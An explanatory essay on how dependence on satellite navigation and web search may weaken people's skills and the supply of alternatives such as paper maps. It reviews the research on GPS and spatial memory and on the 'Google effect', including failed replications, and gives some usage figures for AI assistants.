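# How dependence on satellite navigation and web search weakened their alternatives, and what this suggests about reliance on AI assistants

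## How reliance on a tool can weaken what it replaced

People usually have some way of doing a task before a new tool does it for them. Before satellite navigation, drivers found their way by paper map, signposts and memory, and pilots steered by radio beacons. Before web search, people with factual questions called a reference librarian or opened an encyclopedia. Before AI assistants, programmers stuck on a bug read the manual or asked strangers on a forum, and some still do. Here, *alternative* means any way of doing the task without the tool, including a person's own skill.

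New tools mostly spread because they work better, and most people who adopt them benefit. But the alternatives can weaken as a result. People who stop practising a skill may lose it. If enough people stop buying maps or visiting forums, whoever provides them may stop, and people who would happily have kept using them then need the tool too. Everyone has less to fall back on when the tool fails. Critics have raised this concern about satellite navigation, web search and, most recently, AI assistants, meaning systems built on a large language model that answer questions or carry out tasks in conversation or inside other software.

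### When the tools arrived

The United States runs GPS, the best-known satellite navigation system, and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that this would end at midnight on 1 May and that civilian users would be able to fix their position up to ten times more accurately. According to *Selective Availability*, an official US page named after the old policy, the government does not intend ever to resume the practice, and in 2007 it decided to order its next generation of satellites without the feature. Dashboard receivers spread over the following years, and Google put free turn-by-turn directions on Android phones in late 2009. Web search developed over much the same period, with AltaVista opening in 1995 and Google in 1998.

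AI assistants are far more recent. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and passed a billion active users in 2026, according to CTV News. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion active users a week by September. The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a person who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, can be counted twice.

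Surveys are a better guide to how many people use assistants, at least in the US. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026, 49% said they used AI chatbots, 24% used them daily, and 42% used them to search for information. The share of users was 33% in 2024, but Pew has since changed the wording of the question, so the size of the rise is a little uncertain. In the 2026 survey, 60% also said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, such as Google's AI Overview.

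### The chain, one step at a time

Spelled out, the worry is a sequence of six claims:

1. People adopt a tool.
2. They practise the old skill less.
3. They buy, visit or contribute to the alternatives less.
4. Suppliers cut the alternatives.
5. People who still wanted the alternatives must use the tool.
6. A failure of the tool then costs more than it would have before.

Each of these is a separate factual claim that can be true of one tool and false of another, and any step can happen without leading to the next.

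Adoption is the easiest to establish, but it comes in degrees. Someone who uses an assistant for every work email but nothing else still exercises most of their skills as much as before.

When a tool does the mental work, its user almost by definition gets less practice. Psychologists call this habit *cognitive offloading*. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it broadly as physical action that makes a task easier by changing its mental demands, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The narrower kind that matters here is letting an outside aid do remembering or reasoning that one would otherwise do oneself. Offloading need not do lasting harm. It becomes *deskilling* only if the person loses, through lack of practice, an ability they once had, and this needs its own evidence. Comparing people who use a tool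 heavily with people who don't cannot settle the question, because people with a poor sense of direction, for example, have more reason to rely on satellite navigation in the first place.

Use of the alternatives can also fall for other reasons. A forum can lose visitors because its moderators drove them off, and a map can lose buyers because its price went up. Some tools send people to the alternatives, at least for a while. For example, a search engine that lists a library's catalogue may bring the library readers it would never have had. The kind of use that falls also matters. A *knowledge commons* is a body of knowledge, such as Wikipedia or the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, that anyone can read and that depends on voluntary contributions. It can lose most of its readers without much damage to what it already holds, but losing the few people who write and correct it is much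 more damaging.

Whether suppliers then cut the alternative depends a good deal on who pays for it. A commercial publisher has to watch sales, but a government can keep a radio beacon running for a handful of aircraft or switch off one that plenty of pilots still use. Digital alternatives can stay available after people stop adding to them, since an archive of old answers costs little to keep online, though it goes out of date.

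*Lock-in* occurs when returning to an alternative has become difficult or impossible, even for people who would prefer it and never wanted to switch. Many people may prefer alternatives to AI assistants. In the Pew survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that about three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Among non-users of all ages, six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Not all of these people use forums or reference desks instead, so their number is an upper limit on how many would miss the alternatives.

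The survey also offers slight evidence that some people encounter AI without seeking it out. If 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results and 49% use chatbots, at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot, though these figures don't show whether they mind.

The last claim, about failure, is the one where the tool's benefits can easily outweigh the harm. Suppose a phone saves a driver five minutes a trip and fails once in 500 trips. When it fails, a driver who has a map and can read it loses ten minutes, and a driver with neither loses two hours. Over 500 trips the phone saves 2,500 minutes, so even the driver with no fallback is 2,380 minutes ahead. On these invented figures, it would make little sense to keep practising map-reading just for the one failure.

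But the sum counts each failure as if it affected only one person, while a fault in the satellites or the phone network affects everyone at once, including ambulance crews. Losing two hours at once can also do harm that saving five minutes on each of many trips doesn't undo. So the last claim, that each failure does more harm, can be true even while most users are better off. Judging the effect on society as a whole would require adding up the failures that happen together.

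*Dependence* on a tool means being unable to do a task well, or at all, without it. People can use a tool constantly without depending on it. For example, a taxi driver might use satellite navigation on every trip but still be able to do the job from memory.

### Loss of ability and loss of supply

People can become dependent on a tool in two different ways, which arguments about dependence often conflate. They can lose the ability to use the alternative, as when a driver can no longer read a map. The alternative can also become unavailable, as when a driver can read a map but no shop sells one.

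When people lose an ability by relying on a tool, the loss falls mainly on them, and they can weigh it against the convenience. Someone who decides that mental arithmetic isn't worth keeping up has made a choice about their own life, possibly a sensible one. When the supply of an alternative shrinks because fewer people buy it, the loss also falls on people who never used the tool. One person who stops buying maps has a tiny effect on the remaining buyers and no reason to think about them, but thousands of people doing the same cause harm that nobody chose. Loss of supply is therefore the stronger case for a public remedy, even though loss of ability gets more attention.

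Deskilling and loss of supply also call for different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher has to test the same people over time, or assign some people to use the tool and others to go without. Deskilling also differs from never acquiring the skill. A forty-year-old who used to navigate by map and has grown rusty will probably recover quickly with practice, since people generally relearn things faster than they first learned them. A twenty-year-old who has followed a phone since the first driving lesson has to start from nothing. Comparing the two generations would combine both effects with everything else that differs between people born twenty years apart. Loss of supply is easier to see, because closures and withdrawals leave dates and documents behind, but its cause is hard to find.

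The loss of a skill and the loss of the supplies it needs can reinforce each other, because people who can't read maps don't buy them, and people without maps can't practise. Suppliers also depend on skilled people, such as surveyors, cataloguers and the dozen regulars who answer most of the questions on a small forum. Once these people have retired or left, money alone may not bring the supply back.

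### A map publisher with invented figures

Supply tends to disappear suddenly after a long period of no apparent change. A simple calculation with invented figures shows why.

A publisher makes a road map. Surveying, drawing and office costs come to 200,000 a year however many copies it prints. After paying for paper, printing and the shop's share, it earns 4 on each copy. To cover its costs it must sell

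200,000 / 4 = 50,000 maps a year.

The publisher starts out selling 120,000 maps a year and earns 280,000 more than its costs. Then phone navigation arrives and sales fall. Until they reach 50,000, the people still buying the map lose nothing, because it is as good as it was. At 40,000 sales, the publisher earns 160,000 a year against costs of 200,000, and it closes.

The 80,000 people who left preferred the phone, but the other 40,000 lose the map even though they were still willing to pay the full price.

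The publisher could raise the price. At 40,000 sales it needs to earn 5 per map, so an increase of 1 would be just enough if it lost no buyers. With an increase of 2, it could lose up to 6,666 buyers and still cover its costs. A grant of 40,000 a year, or 1 per remaining buyer, would also keep the map in print.

The publisher could instead cut costs by no longer sending surveyors to check new roads. Suppose this lowers fixed costs to 150,000 and the break-even point to 37,500 sales. At 40,000 sales, the map still covers its costs, but it gradually becomes less accurate. If the errors drive away another 3,000 buyers, the remaining 37,000 sales bring in only 148,000 and the publisher closes. This is a *self-reinforcing decline*, in which a fall in use makes the alternative worse, and that causes a further fall in use. Economists have formal models of when such a decline continues until the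 alternative disappears and when it levels off.

The example depends on there being a single publisher. If two identical publishers split a market of 80,000, each sells 40,000 and loses money. When one closes, the other can pick up most of its customers and do rather well. So the closure of one supplier, which is the kind of event that gets reported, is weak evidence that the alternative has gone, because others may still be selling maps.

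### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

In the example, the phone causes the fall in sales by assumption. A real fall in sales could have other causes, such as people taking fewer driving holidays or a recession hitting the shops. A common way to deal with this is *difference-in-differences*, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

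Take two invented towns, Upton and Norton. Phone navigation starts to work in Upton one spring, when a network company puts up a mast. Norton gets no mast. Map sales over the year before and the year after look like this:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upton (gets the mast) | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Norton (no mast) | 900 | 800 | −100 |

Looking only at Upton, one would blame the phone for 400 lost sales. Comparing the two towns only in the year after, one would say 200. Difference-in-differences takes Norton's fall of 100 as the amount Upton would have lost anyway, and subtracts it:

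(600 − 1,000) − (800 − 900) = −300.

The estimate is that phone navigation cost Upton's shops 300 sales.

This estimate assumes that Upton would have followed the same path as Norton without the mast. Nobody can observe that, because Upton did get the mast, so researchers usually look at earlier years. The assumption looks reasonable if the two towns' sales rose and fell together for five years before the mast went up, but not if Upton's sales were already falling faster. The estimate also depends on whether the towns are compared by the number of maps lost or by the percentage. Norton lost a ninth of its sales. If Upton had lost a ninth too, it would have sold about 889 maps, which makes the phone's effect 289 instead of 300. The difference is trivial here, but the two methods can give very different results when one group is ten times the size of the other.

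The comparison group also has to stay unaffected. If drivers from Norton download directions while visiting Upton, phones reduce Norton's sales too, and the estimated effect in Upton is too small. An unaffected group is hard to find when a tool arrives everywhere at once. The United States stopped degrading the GPS signal for the whole world on the same night, which left no town to compare with. In such cases, researchers have to look for places that adopted the tool late or tasks it does badly.

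## Satellite navigation and people's ability to find their way

People find their way without help in two ways, which they often mix on a single trip. They can build a mental map from landmarks and use it to work out a route. For example, if the church is north of the river and the station is beyond the church, there should be a way through on the left. This takes *spatial memory*, meaning memory for where places are and how they connect. Or they can memorise a series of turns, such as left at the petrol station and then second right, until they can drive the route with little thought. A mental map lets a driver work out a detour when a road closes, which knowing only the turns does not.

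*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) summarises evidence that navigating by mental map and navigating by memorised turns rely on different parts of the brain. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events, while memorised turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to either region impairs the method that depends on it but not the other.

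Turn-by-turn directions exercise neither method well. A driver who follows them has no reason to notice the church or remember the turn, because the phone will announce it again next time. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that following instructions resembles the second method, and they suspect that GPS (a term psychologists use loosely for any app or device that gives directions from satellite signals) may even lead people to overuse that system at the expense of the first. But a driver using a phone connects each turn to a voice rather than to a place, as a driver who has memorised the route would.

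Relying on satellite navigation could leave people knowing a particular place poorly, or it could weaken their general ability to find their way. Someone who follows a phone around Lisbon may know Lisbon badly but be as good as ever at learning Porto on foot. Only the general loss, which would show up in a new place with the phone switched off, counts as deskilling, and it is much harder to demonstrate.

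### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for a general loss of navigation ability in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers used each person's history to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use. Participants also reported how much they relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt, and rated their sense of direction. Then they navigated two virtual mazes without aid.

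In the first maze, twelve paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the distance. Participants see the paths in pairs and learn which path in each pair hides an object. They can learn this as a location ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or as a response ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The experimenters then pair each path with a different neighbour, so the correct path may now be on the other side. People who learned locations still find the object, but those who learned responses tend to go wrong. In the second maze, participants collect objects from four of eight paths, then find the remaining four. Afterwards they explain how they did it and draw a map from memory.

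Three years later, the researchers invited all 50 participants back, and 13 came. The follow-up hadn't been planned, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. The table gives the main correlations between hours of GPS use and performance. A negative figure means that heavier users did worse or, in the last column, that their scores changed for the worse relative to lighter users' scores. An asterisk marks results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as statistically significant.

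| Performance without GPS | 50 drivers, lifetime hours | 13 drivers, hours since first test |
|---|---|---|
| First maze, first trial with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| First maze, second trial with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Second maze, use of a mental map | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Second maze, map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Second maze, landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Second maze, landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

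The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so −0.22 means about 5%. The links among the 50 drivers are therefore weak. The links among the 13 look far stronger, and Dahmani and Bohbot use them to argue that GPS use caused the decline.

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably came before poor spatial memory. They reason that if people with poor spatial memory were using GPS to compensate, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction lower, and they didn't (the correlation was 0.07). The people who used GPS most over the three years didn't report a worsening sense of direction either.

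This argument only works if people's ratings of themselves track their actual spatial memory, and in this experiment they mostly didn't. Self-rated sense of direction had no significant link with any measure in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on the trials with new pairs. Someone with weak spatial memory could easily think it was fine. The follow-up check is even less informative, because the confidence interval for the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relationship. The study also didn't assign drivers' GPS use, so something else, such as a new job that left less time for exploring, could have both increased GPS use and weakened spatial memory.

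The small sample is also a problem. Dahmani and Bohbot judged significance by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from their own participants to see how much the correlation varies. With 13 people, this tends to make results look more certain than they are. A textbook one-sided test, adjusting for two other variables as they did, would require a correlation of about 0.52 in magnitude. The −0.68 exceeds that threshold, the −0.52 roughly equals it, and the −0.32 falls well short. For the 50 drivers the threshold is about 0.24, and four of the five asterisked figures fall below it. Oddly, the first maze showed the link on the first trial for the 50 but only on the second trial for the 13.

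Still, the results look like more than noise. The paper reports 55 correlations between GPS habits and performance, and 16 were significant, all in the direction of worse performance. Chance alone would produce two or three. The correlations overlap heavily, since they come from the same people doing the same two tasks, but the pattern is suggestive. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions and call for a larger replication. A correlation between GPS use and change in performance also doesn't establish that anyone's ability fell, because it would look the same if light users had improved with practice while heavy users stayed the same.

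### Larger samples and pooled results

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18 in a meta-analysis. They separated three outcomes:

- **Environmental knowledge**, such as drawing a map of a place or pointing towards something out of sight: a correlation with GPS use of −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.08).
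- **Self-rated sense of direction**: −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12).
- **Wayfinding**, meaning success in getting to a destination: 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41), which is not significant.

The first two links are small but fairly solid as correlations. The second weakens Dahmani and Bohbot's argument, because across the wider literature people who use GPS more do seem to think they have a poorer sense of direction. Miola and colleagues conclude that the influence probably runs both ways.

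Most of the wayfinding experiments measured how well people did while using GPS, so the wayfinding result is not evidence that the skill survives. Miola and colleagues note a lack of evidence on how people plan and choose routes afterwards without GPS. They also rated about 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

The results for environmental knowledge depend a lot on the type of study. All the studies that asked people about their everyday GPS use found that heavier users did worse, but these studies can't distinguish cause from effect. Of the six experiments that gave some people GPS and others something else, two found worse knowledge with GPS, two found better and two found no difference. One of the two favourable experiments let people use the device during the test, so its result is hardly evidence that GPS helped them learn.

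The closest study in the review to a trial of long-term use is a 2018 experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues. They compared people who navigated with augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months with people who had no aid, and found no effect on wayfinding or estimates of direction. Participants used the glasses for roughly 40 hours in total, far less than a habitual user gets in a few years, and Miola and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high.

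Other surveys and tests have had mixed results. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, studied 249 people, mostly students, and found that those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower. They were also worse at learning the layout of a new place when this was measured directly. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, found no link between reliance on GPS and measured performance. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, used two weeks of Google Maps records from the phones of 217 Canadians and Australians instead of asking them to recall their use. Use had no significant link with sense of direction or the ability to rotate shapes mentally. It did rise with distance travelled, which suggests that hours of GPS use partly measure how much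 someone travels.

By contrast, *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026), a field study of 195 walkers, found that regular users of navigation apps were better at recalling which way a route had turned. This result concerns memory for turns, whereas Dahmani and Bohbot's theory predicts that GPS would damage memory for layout.

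### What people learn on a single trip

The evidence that people learn less about a particular route when a device directs them is stronger, because experimenters can control who gets the device. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an early experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, who asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city, on routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. A phone with GPS guided 22 of them, 23 used a paper map, and the rest walked each route once with a researcher before trying it alone. The GPS group stopped more often, walked further and went more slowly than the map group. They also drew poorer maps of the routes afterwards. Those who had first walked the routes with a researcher did best.

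Phones in 2008 had small screens and unfamiliar software, so the slower walking is probably weak evidence about GPS today. Later studies also found poorer memory. In an experiment in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, people whose device showed them the route recognised fewer scenes from it than people who planned their own route on a paper map. *Augmented Reality Indoor Wayfinding in Hospital Environments* (2026) compares paper maps with directions overlaid on a view of the building. Paper-map users generally drew detailed sketches with landmarks and junctions, while people with the overlay tended to draw a simple string of turns. The sketches are consistent with how each group navigated, although the comparison is qualitative.

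Brain imaging shows which brain activity drops out when people follow directions instead of choosing their own route. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people the streets of Soho in London. The next day they scanned the participants' brains during ten films of walks through the area. In five films, participants had to choose the shortest way to a destination at each junction, and in the other five, the experimenters told them which button to press.

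When people navigated for themselves, activity in the rear of the right hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more connecting streets than the last one, and fell as they entered one with fewer. Javadi and colleagues think the hippocampus was calling up the possible routes ahead. At forced detours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with the number of options people had to consider. Neither pattern appeared when people followed instructions.

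The Soho experiment observed the same people in one session, so it shows what the brain doesn't do during a guided walk and nothing about lasting change. Javadi went further in an interview with O'Connor (2019) for *Ditch the GPS. It's ruining your brain*, saying that brain areas people use less tend to shrink, which the experiment didn't measure. O'Connor also notes that London's taxi drivers have more grey matter in the hippocampus from memorising the city's streets. This is good evidence that a great deal of navigation can change the brain. But ordinary drivers with a road atlas never memorised a whole city, so they give up much less practice by switching to a phone. O'Connor acknowledges that the effect of years of daily GPS use on the hippocampus is unknown.

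### What GPS gives in return

GPS usually helps people find their way while they are using it. Miola and colleagues' review includes eight experiments that measured wayfinding during use, and in six of them people with GPS did better than people with a map, a compass, printed directions or no aid. In one of the six, by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed a route made fewer errors than those with a map or compass but learned less about the layout. More recently, *Actionable Guidance Outperforms Map and Compass Cues in Demanding Immersive VR Wayfinding* (2026) reports that people in a virtual maze did best with arrows, less well with a small map and worst with a compass.

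People also use GPS for things that a mental map can't provide. In Topete and colleagues' surveys, people most often used GPS to estimate journey time and traffic, whatever their navigational ability, and they used it less in places they knew. This pattern looks more like sensible use of a tool than helpless dependence.

The gains are probably largest for people who get lost easily, since they may otherwise stay at home. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers with an average age of 71, of whom 82% used GPS. Among those who scored poorly on a test of orientation, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000. Morrissey and colleagues take this as a sign that GPS keeps people driving. But people who drive more may simply be more likely to buy GPS, and the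 comparison included only 44 non-users.

Among the same drivers, those who used GPS more often felt less sure of their sense of direction but did no worse on the tests of orientation and memory. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that these drivers developed their skills before GPS became common. If so, the result is weak evidence about younger drivers.

For some users, losing this knowledge can have much worse consequences than a few minutes' delay. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. The direct route a GPS device suggests may cross dangerous ground, and a device failure far from home can be fatal.

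### Whether better design reduces the loss

The best design for a navigation device depends on why people learn less when a device guides them. One explanation, which Dahmani and Bohbot favour, is that people are disengaged and don't learn because they don't make decisions. If so, the device should give less instruction. The other is that the screen draws their attention away from the street. In that case, the device could still give full directions, but off the screen, or use them to point out the surroundings.

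So far, giving people less instruction has not improved their spatial learning. Savino and colleagues compared turn-by-turn directions with a plain preview of the route on a map, which leaves the walker to work out the turns. They found no significant difference in errors, in glances at the phone or in how well people could draw the route afterwards. The preview didn't produce the extra learning that the disengagement theory predicts, though 44% of people in their separate survey preferred it. *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation* reports three experiments in which a brief look at a map added nothing measurable to what people learned by moving around a virtual town or village.

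Less instruction can also hurt the people who need the most help. Takahashi and Ishikawa, in *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, showed tourists only an arrow pointing towards their destination, and those with a poor sense of direction tended to walk further.

There is more support for the attention explanation. Gardony and colleagues, whose work Dahmani and Bohbot discuss, gave people an aid that showed the distance and bearing of the target but let them choose every turn. It still impaired their memory of the place, which disengagement alone can't easily explain. Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Navigating by Design*, randomly assigned 75 students to spoken directions, on-screen directions or both in a driving simulator. Those who only heard directions were later better at retracing the turns and remembering the order of scenes. Students with a good sense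 of direction retraced the route better under every kind of guidance, but the type of guidance affected them about as much as it affected the other students. The experiment had no unguided group, so it can't show how much of the loss spoken directions avoid.

Sound can also direct attention to the surroundings. *Navig-AI-tion* (2026) describes Soundscape, a system that guided walkers with a continuous sound that seemed to come from a particular direction, and improved their memory of where points of interest were. Directions can also refer to landmarks ("turn right after the library"), and Morrissey and colleagues cite an experiment in which such directions improved what people learned about an unfamiliar area. Adding landmarks seems the most promising change, because the device still chooses the route and announces every turn, so a person with a poor sense of direction gets as much help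 as before. However, these experiments measure what people remember of the place they have just been through, and a driver who remembers more of one city may be no better at learning another.

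## Web search, memory and the skill of finding information

People kept facts outside their own heads long before computers. In many couples, one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows when the car insurance runs out, so neither has to know both. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, which means remembering who or what holds a fact instead of the fact itself. It works as long as each partner knows what the other knows and can ask. A partner who is left alone may lose the facts that the other remembered.

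Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner proposed in *Google effects on memory* (2011) that the internet had become a primary store of this kind. The idea that people don't retain what they can look up soon became known as the "Google effect". It could mean that people hold fewer facts in their heads or that they have become worse at memorising, and only the second would be deskilling.

### The four experiments

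The first experiment tested whether people who don't know an answer start thinking about computers. Harvard undergraduates answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They got 98% of the easy questions right and 47% of the hard ones. After each block they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key for the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. In this variant of the Stroop task, a word already on someone's mind distracts them and slows their response. Participants responded more slowly to computer words such as "Google" and "browser" than to words such as "Nike" and "piano", and the gap was wider after hard questions.

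In the second experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase everything. The experimenters also told some people in each group to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more, and the instruction to remember made no significant difference.

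The last two experiments involved 62 students at Columbia University. In the third, a message after each statement said that the computer had saved it, saved it to a particular folder or erased it. Participants later saw the statements again, some with small changes, and had to say whether each had changed. They did best on the statements they thought the computer had erased. In the fourth, the computer saved every statement to one of six folders with bland names such as "Facts" and "Items", and participants remembered the folders better than the statements.

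The comparison in the fourth experiment was not quite fair. Participants had to recall the statements without any prompt, but the question about the folder reminded them which statement it concerned. Someone guessing among six folders would also be right about one time in six, but would have almost no chance of guessing a statement correctly.

The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that none of the experiments involved the internet, and suggested that people might have shown the same pattern if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. Folders are also a poor model of web search, because someone who searches needs to remember only roughly what to type, not where anything is.

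If the results on recall are right, they are evidence against deskilling. People who thought they would lose the statements remembered more of them, so they could still memorise when they saw a reason to. Those who expected the statements to be saved gave up particular facts, which they would miss only if the saved copy were lost.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Two well-known failed replications concern only the first experiment. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals published between 2010 and 2015, and 13 of them replicated. The team generally chose the first experiment with a significant result in each paper, so they tested the colour-naming task and not the memory experiments.

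In their replication, Camerer and colleagues compared response times to computer words and general words after hard questions, testing 104 people at first and 234 in all. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, the difference was in the same direction as in the original study but far from significant (p = 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 in the pooled data). The full sample had about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The team had planned for 90%, but the original paper misreported its sample as 46 people instead of 69, which made their calculation inaccurate. A much smaller effect could still exist.

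The original researchers had not replied to requests for materials. After the result came out, Sparrow objected that participants should have memorised a new six-digit number before every word, not one number per block, and that words like "Altavista" had become outdated since she ran the experiment in 2006. Hesselmann (2020) therefore tried again in Berlin and reported the results in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. He used a new number for every word, showed each word only once and chose up-to-date terms such as "WhatsApp", after checking that people associated them with the internet.

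After hard questions, the 89 people in his main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. He had excluded people over 44, contrary to his registered plan, but including them strengthened the evidence against an effect. Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also failed to find the effect.

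Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. Its main text reported the crucial comparison for only four words (Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike), with no explanation of the choice. Each person saw each word once per block, so the averages came from very few key presses. The simpler result, that computer words slow people down, might occur only because people read rarer words more slowly.

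The first experiment probably doesn't hold up, but this matters little to whether people depend on web search, since they can use a phone to find answers even if computer words don't slow them down in a laboratory. In Berlin, 73% of respondents said they would look up a hard question online.

The memory experiments have a separate and more mixed record, which press accounts sometimes confuse with the first. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, treats the 2018 project as a failure to reproduce the memory result, which the project never tested. But it also describes a conference that year where many researchers reported that they had not found better memory for deleted information.

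In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that participants who first practised with a computer that reliably saved their work later remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones. When the practice showed them that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. A second experiment, using ten trivia topics, again found the difference when saving was reliable. This makes sense, since few people would rely on a computer to keep a fact if they didn't trust it to save their work.

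*Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023) repeated versions of the second and fourth experiments with middle-school pupils in California. Among 20 pupils, those told to remember the statements recalled 24% of the ones they expected to lose and 15% of the ones they expected to keep. Those not told to remember them recalled 26% and 13%. Both gaps are in the same direction as the 2011 result, but Nagam used one-sided tests, and neither gap would be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

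In the second part, 22 pupils got a prompt for both the fact and the folder, which removed the unfairness of the original. They recalled 31% of the facts and 35% of the locations, with no significant difference. Guessing among the five possible locations would be right a fifth of the time, so these pupils may have known the facts better than the locations. The order of the questions made a bigger difference, as pupils recalled about 45% of the facts when asked for the fact first, but only 16% when asked for the folder first. Nagam suggests that remembering where a fact is makes it unnecessary to remember the fact. With so few pupils, this evidence is tentative.

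### Pooled estimates

The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), which shares its short title with the 2011 paper, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. It measured the effect in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The studies it cites as examples cover varied material.

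| Group in the review | Examples of studies in it | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | The 2011 paper; phone-based memory training for older adults | 0.73 (0.22 to 1.24) |
| Behaviour | The 2011 paper; reading exam texts on screen or paper | 0.39 (0.16 to 0.61) |
| Confidence in one's own mind | Memory for Snapchat and text messages | 0.91 (0.23 to 1.59) |
| Cognitive measurement | Lingering effects of smartphone use | 0.56 (−0.15 to 1.28) |
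| Brain and body measures | Brain activity after training in web search | 1.01 (−0.12 to 2.13) |

Gong and Yang averaged studies of whether people read better on paper with studies of whether they forget what a computer has saved. These questions have little to do with each other, so the average doesn't estimate either effect. The individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, which also suggests they measure different things. Gong and Yang left out unpublished studies, a serious gap in a field where researchers have described failures at conferences. They also conclude from a coefficient of −1.04 that North Americans are more susceptible to the effect than people elsewhere, but by their own convention positive numbers mean a stronger effect, so the coefficient seems to point the other way. The review doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much less people remember of what they can look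 up.

Studies of other kinds of saving do find a cost. In *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of works of art remembered them substantially worse than people who only looked at them, and *The cost of saving* reports that both photos and screenshots impair memory. (The phrase "digital amnesia" comes from surveys by Kaspersky, a firm that sells security software, according to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*.)

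Saving what they have studied also helps people learn new material, a benefit the trivia experiments weren't designed to detect. Three experiments in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed this, though one of them found worse memory for the saved words. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) reports that offloading helps more when people have to use the aid than when they can choose whether to use it. It also reports that offloading narrows the differences in performance between people, which suggests that those with weaker memories gain most.

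### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

When couples share the work of remembering, they usually know which partner remembers a fact. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, argues that people who search the web lose track of whether they know a fact themselves or found it online. He ran eight experiments with 1,917 participants in total. In one comparison, described in the British magazine New Statesman (2022), people who answered general knowledge questions with Google were more likely to agree with statements such as "I am smart" than people who answered without the internet. They were also more likely to overestimate how well they would do in a quiz without Google.

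This could simply be the pleasant effect of getting answers right, but another of Ward's comparisons is harder to explain that way. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that participants answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say whether each answer had come from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and were more likely to attribute something they had looked up to their own memory. Ward's explanation is that a search engine delivers an answer so quickly that people barely notice asking.

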